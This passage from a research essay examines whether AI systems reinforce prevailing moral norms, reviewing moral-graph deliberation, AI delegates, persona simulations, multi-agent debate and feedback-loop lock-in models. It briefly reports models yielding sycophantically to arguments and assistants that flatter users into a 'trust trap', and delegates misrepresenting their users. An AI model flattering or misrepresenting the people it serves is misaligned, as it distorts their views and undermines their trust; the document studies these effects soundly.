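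This procedure separates how many people hold a value from how many recognise it as an improvement. Suppose 80 people out of 100 would tell a worried teenager to follow her family's beliefs, and five would first help her work out what she believes herself. The first value would win a vote 80 to 5. But if 50 of the 80 compare the two values and conclude that moving from their own to the other would be a gain in wisdom, the arrows will point to the value that five people held. Something similar happened in the experiment, where the values of women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had designated them as experts. About 89% of the participants considered the final graph fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

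Of the four designs, the moral graph therefore has the best chance of advancing a minority moral view. Polis can show that such a view exists and whether it has wider appeal. The Habermas Machine can soften a majority's statement in response to it, and with a proportional veto could guarantee a large minority more than that. Only the moral graph lets a view win through the judgment of people who did not initially hold it, which is how most successful moral reforms have spread.

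The method still depends on present standards, since people decide what is wiser with the moral sense they already have. A participant in 1850 might have judged that a person who moved from opposing slavery to accepting it "as a practical necessity" had matured. The method could work for a view whose appeal people can recognise once they see it, but fail for one they could appreciate only after years of changed circumstances. The language model that interviews people and describes their values can also make an unfamiliar value sound more conventional than it is. Asking whether somebody became wiser also makes "yes" a more likely answer. It would help to show half of the judges the move from value A to value B and the other half the reverse. If most people in both halves saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would reflect the question more than the values.

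## Simulated reflection, with models standing in for people

The mediators in the previous section need people to write opinions and vote. In simulated reflection, a model predicts or acts out what people would conclude if they thought about a question for longer, with little or no input from them. This could weaken status quo bias, because nobody has to find the time to reconsider a familiar practice. It could also strengthen the bias if the model repeats current opinion and others treat the result as a considered judgment.

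### Following the values people would have on reflection

The idea predates chatbots: in 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky partly wanted to leave room for moral growth, since an AI that carried out one generation's wishes could make that generation's mistakes permanent.

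In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) points out that AI developers already work much as a person does in seeking reflective equilibrium. They collect judgments from raters, write principles, test each against the other and adjust the model. Brophy recommends the "wide" version of this method, in which judgments and principles must also fit background theories from fields such as psychology. Norman Daniels, the philosopher who developed this version, wanted those theories to have support that is largely independent of the moral judgments they help to test. Brophy's main criticism of current practice is that developers use the written principles to correct the model but never revise the principles in response to what emerges in training.

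Critics have long called reflective equilibrium conservative because it starts from judgments people already hold. Brophy replies that background theories can overturn those judgments. This reply is weaker for a simulation, where the judgments, principles and theories all come from one model that learned them from the same text. That text includes experiments on pain in fish, for example, but the model may underweight them relative to the much more common assumption that fishing raises no moral question.

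A simulation of moral reflection has to predict correctly how people's views would change. Suppose 20% of people support a reform now and 60% would support it after a month of study. A model that answers "20%" matches current opinion polls but underestimates support after study by 40 points.

### Delegates for absent users

*Habermolt* describes a public website where AI delegates deliberate for their users. By May 2026, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. A delegate first interviews its user and writes a "memory", a free-text document about the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which the memory seems sufficient to represent the user. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. Users can also send their delegate to a particular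 deliberation, after it interviews them about the topic. They can edit everything it produces, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them.

Opinions that delegates wrote from memory alone were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for the memory-only opinions and 0.649 for the others, on a scale where 1 means the texts have the same meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 memory-only opinions began with the same words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it fits the suspicion that the model fills gaps in the memory with its own view of the subject.

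Of 91 people whose delegates had submitted opinions through the site, only eight had ever revised one. A revision usually changes the memory and therefore later opinions, but it leaves earlier opinions on similar subjects unchanged. The site also cannot distinguish edits that fix a delegate's mistake from edits by users who have changed their minds, and only the second kind is a sign of reflection.

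The site's method for handling new statements favors old ones. When somebody adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of each existing delegate's ranking until the delegate next reviews it. Each delegate has only one ranking on record per deliberation, so such reviews seem to be rare. Suppose 20 delegates have ranked the statements and the leading one is in the top half of 14 rankings. A new statement then trails it by 14 to 6, even if all 20 users would prefer the new one. Nine more delegates would have to join and prefer the new statement before it took the lead.

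*Habermolt* also compares ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method produced the statements that best matched the delegates' views, but they tended to be vague. The most practical statements came from a single model instructed to be specific, but they matched the delegates' views less well. This trade-off puts reform at a disadvantage, because a proposal for change has to say who should do what. It is still unknown whether any of this changes the users' own views.

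### What a model keeps when it plays somebody else

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, studied how much a model's values change when it plays different people. They gave seven models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two standard questionnaires about morals and values. Each model answered each questionnaire as 200 random personas, with details such as age, religion, occupation and country. On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single point of a six-point scale. The models also ranked values in nearly the same order with and without personas, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

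To measure this inertia, the researchers used

*I* = 1 − *H* / log₂ 6,

where *H* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. *I* is 0 if all six points are equally common and 1 if every persona gives the same answer. An even split between two points gives 0.61, and an even split among three gives 0.39. Questions about harm averaged 0.46 and questions about fairness 0.50, while those about loyalty, authority and purity averaged between 0.17 and 0.20.

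Real people also largely agree that it is wrong to hurt a defenceless animal, so some of this uniformity may be accurate. Personas did affect the answers on some subjects. In three of the models, the average score for valuing tradition ranged from 2.48 for people with no religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians, though that gap could reflect a stereotype. All seven models are now old.

This inertia makes agreement among simulated people hard to interpret. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on people's wishes converging as they reflect. If a simulated farmer, priest and accountant all end up putting fairness first, they may agree because reflection leads everybody there, or because the same model wrote all three answers.

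*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with real people. The researchers gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from two national surveys. GPT-6 Sol's answers differed from those of the matching demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women, the personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 and reversed it in 51. The personas were also too uniform. Under the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region made the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

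A stand-in should also show about as much status quo bias as the people it represents. Otherwise, it would make them seem more or less ready for change than they are. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), GPT models received demographic details and chat transcripts for the 1,100 people in the chatbot experiment described earlier, and had to choose as each person would. The table shows the size of the bias (Cohen's *h*) after a simple conversation. The last three columns are for GPT-4.1 under different instructions.

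| Problem | People | "You are a participant" | "Answer naturally, as a human" | "Be highly susceptible to biases" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Academic jobs | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

An *h* of 0.46 is equivalent to a rise from 39% to 61% when an option becomes the status quo, and 2.78 to a rise from about 1% to 99%. Pilli and Nallur conclude that GPT-4.1 reproduced human bias accurately under the first two instructions, because it was biased in exactly the problems where people were. This agreement is about whether a bias exists, not its size, and in the jobs problem a moderate tendency in people was a near certainty in the model. Telling the model to be biased produced a strong preference for the status quo in every problem. GPT-5 matched people less well than GPT-4.1 under the first two instructions.

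The evidence that GPT-4.1 correctly predicted when people would be unbiased is also doubtful. It depends on an investment problem for which the paper reports almost no human bias. But in the paper's table of choices, 74% of people chose the moderate-risk company when it was the status quo and only 22% chose it when it was not, which would be a large bias.

The models represented individuals poorly. GPT-4.1's best score for predicting people's choices was 0.685. By the paper's counts, someone who always guessed the most common answer to each version of a problem would have been right about 70% of the time. Replacing a participant's side of the conversation with random text lowered the models' scores only slightly, so they made little use of what the person had said.

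### A record of past values as an anchor

More information about a person might help, but any record describes them as they were when it was made. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses the resulting "anchoring problem" for personalised advisers. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two pictures of its user, one of the person now and one of the person they want to become, and recommends whatever would bring the two closer together. A lapsed vegetarian might tell this adviser that she no longer minds eating meat. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold her old values and be making excuses. An adviser that "drops anchor" sticks to her old values and will miss a real change, while one that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever she says now, including any excuses.

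Lang's answer is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser asks the user what she used to believe, what changed and whether she has met similar demands before. It revises its picture of her if her answers support the change. By default, it supports the outlook she has endorsed after deliberation, though she can challenge this. It asks for stronger justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained.

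Both rules favour the values a person already has. Lang limits the effect by asking users to justify only the claim that their values have changed, not the new values. A person who has spent months reading about farm animals could easily meet that standard.

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a harder case. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely sharing his slave society's prevailing view that this is wrong. His change of course is large, and he has no theory to justify it. He also feels guilty, and Lang counts the feeling of having betrayed one's moral integrity as evidence of weak will. An adviser that followed these signs would help Huck become the person he thinks he should be, someone who would turn Jim in. Lang concedes that the signs can mislead, citing Huck, but offers none that would have identified him as an exception.

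In co-reasoning, an adviser therefore needs to question the old value as closely as the new one. It might ask Huck why he thinks Jim belongs to anybody, as well as why he has stopped acting on that belief. A paired test could show whether a system does this. One user would report giving up meat after years of eating it, and another would report returning to meat after years without it, with equally good explanations. A system that resisted both changes equally would be favouring its users' earlier values, whereas one that resisted only the first would be favouring the prevailing norm.

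Lang also considers excluding repugnant values, loosely defined as those outside the range of views acceptable today. This would block a user who wanted help becoming a more committed eugenicist, but in a slave society it might also have blocked an abolitionist. Lang prefers to rely on the scrutiny involved in co-reasoning, hoping that bad values are less likely to survive it.

Experiments suggest that a stored record can keep an agent close to its earlier views even without a rule that favours old values. Jang and colleagues had groups of six simulated citizens debate for three rounds. When nothing reminded the agents of their starting positions, about half changed sides. A one-line reminder sharply reduced switching in all six models, perhaps because some agents read it as an instruction. A delegate's memory contains many such reminders. Co-reasoning could keep that memory up to date, but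 only if users take part, and very few did on Habermolt.

### Models that deliberate with one another

A simulation could also have models argue with one another, in the hope that discussion will change their views as it changes people's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 disputed stories from "Am I the Asshole?". When both models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6% to 3.1% of the stories, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

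GPT-4.1 initially found the storyteller blameless in about 80% of cases, far more often than its partners did. It almost never changed its verdict in those debates, so when a pair agreed, they nearly always agreed on GPT-4.1's first verdict. Yet when the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 was one of the two that conformed most to earlier speakers. Because its willingness to change its verdict depended so much on the format, its behaviour in a debate reveals little about the strength of the arguments. When a pair reached agreement after disagreeing, the values they cited also became 30% to 60% more similar. A transcript can therefore look like genuine agreement even when the format largely determined which model changed its verdict.

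Groups of models can also move away from conventional rules. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), two or three copies of a model discussed dilemmas for six rounds and then rated how acceptable an act was. Like people, all six models became more willing in groups to accept direct harm to one person to benefit several others, such as pushing somebody to their death to save five. But the groups did not become more willing to act in general, and the pooled results showed no change in omission bias. Some shifts also went against the utilitarian standard, since groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some acts with the worst overall results.

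Discussion may not have caused this shift, because Keshmirian and colleagues compared groups that wrote for six rounds with models that answered alone, without those rounds. Jang and colleagues included a better control, in which each simulated citizen wrote the same number of turns but saw only its own. In five of six models, groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion whether or not members could read one another, so much of the apparent persuasion came from the models' own continued writing.

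How far a model moves toward another view also depends on how far that view is from its own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, recorded eight models' positions on 78 moral dilemmas using a seven-point scale, then showed them arguments for other positions. Models typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the argued position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. In group discussions, the more capable models tended to resist a majority but gave in when everyone else disagreed with them.

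People also tend to discount views far from their own, so a simulation that does this may be realistic. It would still be a poor guide to what people would think after long reflection. Opposition to an accepted practice often starts as a view far from most people's own, and many people came to accept such views over years, through intermediate positions that a three-round debate is too short for.

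### Checking a simulation against real changes of mind

Researchers usually check simulated people against opinion surveys because surveys are plentiful. Comparing survey results with the model's answers before reflection doesn't test whether the model predicts how reflection changes people's views. Comparing them with its answers after reflection is worse, because every departure from current opinion counts as an error. A developer who kept adjusting the model to improve that score would train it to predict that people's views stay the same after reflection.

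Deliberative polls provide a better standard. In these events, a representative sample of people answer questions, read balanced material, discuss the issues and then answer again. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 registered voters. They built a persona for each voter, gave it the event's briefing material and compared its change of opinion with the real one. The table shows the change in hostility toward the other party on an 11-point scale. The last column, which is not from their study, is

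*S* = 1 − (*m* − *h*)² / *h*²,

where *m* is the model's change and *h* the human one. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of no change scores 0.

| Respondents | Change in hostility | Distance from people | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 | −14.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 | −29.0 |
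| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 | −32.2 |

DeepSeek came closest to the human result because its answers hardly changed. Ranking models by distance alone would reward this, even when the standard is how people changed their minds. By the score *S*, no model did better than a forecast of no change. Three models' answers moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and GPT-5.1's moved in the wrong direction.

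The comparison is not quite even, since the voters also met in small groups and questioned experts, while the personas only read the briefing. But another result suggests that the personas were not responding properly to reasons. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points among both the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas, more than three times the drop among people who had deliberated about politics.

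Jang and colleagues ran a similar check using a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% initially, 59.3% after they had studied the subject, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Among simulated agents based on real survey respondents, initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the agents debated, most favored stopping construction, whichever of the six models was used. Their support for resuming was 10 to 29 points below the panel's final figure, while predicting no change in the panel's initial support would have been off by about two points.

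A poll like this one, in which overall opinion barely moved, can show that a model predicts changes that didn't happen, but it can't expose a model that never predicts change. A good test therefore needs questions on which opinion moved substantially, and in different directions, so that a model can't score well by always predicting change or always predicting none. The large shift on prisons in the British citizens' assembly would be a more useful test case. New polls are best, because the results of old ones may be in a model's training data. That was not the main problem in the Korean case, since giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

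Predicting the average change in opinion is not enough either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls to judge how AI influences real people. Across 4,088 conversations and 65 policy questions, chatbots shifted opinions by amounts similar to the polls, but people's opinions became more spread out after the conversations and closer together after the polls. A simulation could likewise predict the right average but be wrong about who changes their mind, and those people matter most for understanding how a minority view might spread.

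Even a model that passed all these tests would predict only what people conclude after a few days of discussion. In an accurate simulation of a citizens' assembly in a slave society, the simulated citizens might well endorse slavery. A partial safeguard, similar to the reversal test, is to run each simulation twice, once with the practice in force and once with it already abolished. If the simulated citizens defend whichever arrangement they are told is current, their conclusion is not a reason to keep either.

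## Formal models and usage records of long-run change

Developers train new models partly on text and ratings from people who have used earlier ones. If a model makes its users slightly more attached to present norms, its successor may learn that attachment from them and reinforce it in its own users. A one-afternoon experiment can't show this. The available evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people's judgments pass through a machine to other people, from mathematical models, and from records of what people write to chatbots or with a chatbot's help.

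### A bias that grows as it passes through a machine

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 50 people look at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judge whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then judged new arrays and saw the network's answer after giving each of their own. They showed no bias at first, but by the last block 61% of their initial answers were "more sad".

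The bias did not grow when people took the network's place in the chain, partly because participants deferred less to other people than to the network. They changed their answer in 33% of cases where the network disagreed with them, but in only 11% where another person did.

The network exaggerated the bias because a system that predicts the most likely answer will rely on a small lean in the data when it has little other information. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers and switched 3% of them to "sad", it learned a bias of exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same small lean, it answered "sad" every time. Moral questions that divide people may resemble the second case. If 53% of raters side with a custom and their verdicts are otherwise hard to predict, a model could learn to favor the custom every time.

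The tasks had right answers, however, and an accurate algorithm helped. In an experiment on judging the movement of dots, it reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought this algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had equally strong effects. The chain with the faces also stopped after one pass, since nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), researchers have yet to study the full loop, in which people's altered behaviour becomes training data for the next system.

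### The lock-in model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically what many passes could do. The model has *N* agents, one AI and its *N* − 1 users, who all estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user takes a new measurement with some random error. Each user keeps a private estimate based on their own measurements, and combines it with the AI's broadcast to form an overall belief. The AI produces its broadcast by combining the users' overall beliefs.

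Everyone weights beliefs by confidence, which for a private estimate grows in proportion to the number of measurements. A trust weight reduces the confidence that a listener grants to a speaker. With a weight of 1, the listener accepts the speaker's stated confidence in full, and with a weight of 0.1, the listener counts only a tenth of it. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. If *p* is a user's confidence from measurements alone and *q* is overall confidence, then

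*q*(user, next step) = *p*(user, next step) + λ₂ × *q*(AI, now).

The trouble comes from double counting. A user who tells the AI that the number is about 40 gets back an answer based partly on that same 40, and treats it as independent confirmation. The user then reports the estimate with more confidence, and the AI counts it again. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group locks in on a false value if

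(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the strength of the echo after one round trip. For each unit of confidence that the AI broadcasts, every user adopts λ₂ units, and the AI takes back λ₁ times that amount from each of the *N* − 1 users. With 100 users and one AI, *N* is 101, and equal trust in both directions gives these results:

| Trust each way | Echo after one round trip | What happens |
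|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 | The echo fades and beliefs approach the truth |
| 0.1 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 | The echo never fades; beliefs still approach the truth, but with too much confidence |
| 0.2 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 | The echo grows and the group locks in on a false value |

At a trust of 0.05, all the later echoes of an opinion add up to only a third of its original weight, so new measurements keep correcting the group's belief. At a trust of 0.2, each side still discounts the other's stated confidence by four fifths, but five round trips multiply the weight of an early opinion by 1,024, while the confidence users gain from measuring grows only in proportion to the number of measurements. The group's final belief therefore depends mostly on luck in the first few measurements, and later evidence hardly changes it.

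### How much depends on the assumptions

The trust needed to meet the condition falls as the number of users rises. With a million users, anything above 0.001 each way would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. Suppose the AI gives all its users together the weight of one fully trusted person, so that λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1). The condition then becomes λ₂ > 1, and users would have to treat the AI's answer as stronger evidence than the AI claims it is. The likelihood of lock-in therefore depends on how developers weigh feedback from very large numbers of people, which the model does not specify.

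The users in the model never talk to one another. If they did, and double-counted their friends' opinions too, lock-in would be easier. Suppose that trust between users and the AI is 0.05 each way, and that each user gives each of five friends a weight of 0.16. The loop through friends adds up to 0.8 and the loop through the AI adds 0.25. Together they exceed 1, the threshold for lock-in, although neither would cause it alone. But real friends might discover that they had all got the same idea from the same chatbot, and discount it.

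That would also undermine the assumption that nobody notices the loop. If users and the AI could subtract what they had already told each other, the AI would pool 100 people's evidence without double-counting, and everyone would reach the truth faster than they could alone. Users may also lose trust in an AI that turns out to be wrong. In an extension of the model, lock-in still occurs when trust changes slowly, as long as the echo's strength always stays above 1 by some margin.

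The theorem also doesn't imply that the error will be large. In the example with a trust of 0.2, the final belief is based on early measurements by all 100 users, and the random errors in these measurements mostly cancel out. Its typical error is less than a tenth that of a single measurement. The problem is that the group becomes certain of a slightly wrong value and stops learning.

For moral beliefs, the errors are less likely to cancel. The "measurements" would have to be people's experiences, intuitions and arguments, and people who grew up in the same society share many blind spots. If everyone's intuitions err in the same direction, averaging preserves the error, and even a group with very little trust in its AI will converge on the wrong answer. Some philosophers also deny that there is any moral truth to estimate. If they are right, the model could still describe how early accidents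 lock in a society's opinions, but those opinions would not be false. Qiu and colleagues recognise this difference and say that where there is no objective truth, the danger is convergence on harmful beliefs, giving slavery and racism as examples.

Converging on a false belief is also different from keeping an existing one. The model has no existing norm, and its users start with no opinion. In a real society, the same loop could lead people to abandon a sound custom for a new mistake. The model is more useful for explaining how a belief could become fixed once it dominates than for predicting that today's beliefs will dominate.

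### Assistants that hold people to their own past

A model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, is closer to status quo bias. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, imagine that everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values and tends to keep the user close to them. Meanwhile, the values that best suit social conditions keep changing. Without the random changes and social influence that the full model also includes, the equations are

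change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *r*(*V* − *M*),

where *V* is the user's values, *M* the assistant's picture of them and *E* the values that suit current conditions. The assistant's influence is α, the user learns from experience at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its picture at rate *r*.

If conditions change at a steady pace, the user ends up (α + *r*)/(*rw*) steps behind. The table uses the model's default values, *w* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1. The last column, calculated from the same equations, shows how long a user takes to close half the gap after a sudden change.

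| Assistant's influence (α) | Lag behind steady change | Time to close half of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | about 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | about 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | about 80 steps |

Users are unlikely to notice the delay. Under steady change, the assistant's picture of the user is always ten steps behind, however strongly the assistant influences the user, so the assistant seems equally well matched to its user in every row. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and say that flattery would make it harder to escape. They also describe a "double stagnation" in which institutions respond to what people value, so slower change in people's values slows change in institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

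The assistant here favours a value because its user already held it, which is status quo bias at the level of one person. But the equations describe delay rather than permanent lock-in, since the user eventually catches up completely if conditions stop changing. In the model, keeping up with conditions also counts as success, though Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claim and that resisting society can be a moral necessity. Their remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence and updates faster when its user falls behind. Somebody would have to decide which values suited the times for the assistant to do this.

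Personal assistants and shared models carry different risks. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how people's writing changes as they work with an AI. In the model, the choice between a shared AI and personal ones helps determine whether writers converge on one norm or settle into separate ones. Similarly, a shared moral adviser might draw a whole society toward one view, while personal advisers might keep its disagreements as they are.

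### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 agents and an "authority" that they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds:

- whether public discussion has become stupider since 2016
- whether population decline will be good for young people in the future
- whether *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court ruling on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
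- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis

In each round, the authority received an agent's belief and beliefs from the rest of the group, and returned its own view. The agent then updated its belief according to an assigned level of trust. A second model scored every belief from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. On every topic, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern across eight runs and different starting distributions.

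The instructions may explain part of this result, since they described the authority as an expert, required the agents to take an unambiguous stance, and forbade them to call the issue complex. The authority may also have favored one interpretation from the start. In the published transcripts, it repeatedly described Ginsburg's decision as resilience and dedication. One agent initially said that she had lost her legacy through pride, but after a single consultation it concluded that her resilience justified staying. If GPT-4.1 Nano tends to produce the kinder interpretation, 100 copies of it could converge on that interpretation without any feedback loop.

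Starting some runs with 80 agents on one side and others with 80 on the opposite side would help to separate these explanations. If the initial majority won in both cases, the loop would be preserving whichever view was already dominant. If the same view won in both cases, the model's own bias toward that view would be the likelier cause. The simulation shows that a group of agents can lose its diversity, but the agents moved far from their starting positions, so it offers little evidence that they preserve the status quo.

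### A year of ChatGPT conversations

To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had through a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

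To measure diversity, they imagined drawing two concepts at random from users' messages and finding the smallest branch that contains both. If the tree has *T* concepts and that branch has *B*, the score is

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*.

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score is 0 if the two concepts in every pair are identical, and 1 if they are so unrelated that the smallest branch containing both is the whole tree. If that branch always has 100 concepts, the average of *T*/*B* is 100 and the score is 0.5.

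The measure is very sensitive to repetition, so one big news story could look like a sharp drop in diversity. Suppose one concept, such as a war or an election, makes up a tenth of all mentions and everything else is unrelated. Only 1% of pairs are then identical, but each has a *T*/*B* of 10,000, which raises the average to about 101 and again lowers the score to 0.5.

These were the main results for the value-laden concepts:

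| Comparison | Diversity of users' concepts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, over the whole period | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, over the whole period | Rose |
| After the switch to GPT-4-0125-preview | Trend turned downward |
| After the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Trend turned downward |
| After the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Trend turned downward |

Qiu and colleagues regard the last three rows as their best evidence, because most other influences on users change gradually, while a new version is released on a specific day. They describe sudden but sustained drops, although their method tests for a change in the trend's slope, not a drop in its level. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 also depend on the measure. Two alternative measures of diversity showed no clear effect, and a third showed a possible increase.

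Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, time and other differences. Each additional version update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, it fell just short (*p* = 0.07). Among less active users, diversity rose with use. The researchers suggest that newcomers gradually discover more uses for a chatbot, and that people who find it unhelpful leave.

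Several things other than a feedback loop could have caused the downward turns. A new version may change what people ask for because it is better at some tasks or refuses more requests, even if it has learned nothing from earlier users. People may also move some kinds of work from one model to another, and news events may coincide with an update. With only three dates, such coincidences are hard to rule out, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage. They point out that AI companies could run randomised experiments. For example, a company could give some users a model trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical model trained without them.

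Even a proven loss of conceptual diversity would not show whether users became more attached to prevailing norms, because WildChat records what people discussed, not what they concluded. A thousand messages defending prisons could contain the same concepts as a thousand calling for prison abolition. To find out, researchers would have to classify the positions in the messages and compare them with public opinion at the time.

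### Sameness in arguments, values and writing

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same 195 questions. Among the human essays, 65.3% of the main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans were too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. The nine human writers also discussed religious purification, advertising and cultural differences. The comparison probably overstates how varied ordinary people's arguments are, because the newspaper invited its contributors and had good reason to choose people who would disagree.

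Asking the models for varied essays raised the share of unique arguments to 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which is above the human figure. A typical model still found only about half of the arguments that people had made. All five models together found 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person had made. The arguments they missed could include early arguments for moral reform. But between 40% and 52% of the arguments in each model's varied essays matched nothing in the human essays, so someone who asks for variety may meet ideas that no contributor to the debate had offered.

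Models also cite a narrower range of values than people do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" with those of the forum's users. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values were on both lists, so the models mostly repeated people's most common considerations and left out the rarer ones. Their verdicts matched people's well where people agreed, but where people were evenly split, models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, much as the neural network did with the ambiguous faces.

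However, *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a finding by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that different models agree little with one another on everyday dilemmas. A society that used many models might therefore keep more variety than one that relied on a single popular chatbot, even if each model's answers varied little.

A model's effect on people's writing depends on how they use it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who were allowed to use GPT-4o mini, about half relied on it heavily. The heavy users' essays resembled one another and were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than essays written without AI. People who used the model only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays about as varied as those of the group without it. But participants chose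 how much to use it, and those with weak opinions may have been more willing to let a model write for them.

A second experiment avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many different directions, but the models' revisions all moved them in a similar direction, toward support for the cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The essays became more alike by becoming more favourable to a new technology, so greater similarity does not always favour existing arrangements.

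*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more like one another. It also cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Uniform prose is therefore weak evidence of uniform opinion. Opinions can even diverge, as they did after the chatbot conversations in *DeliberationBench*.
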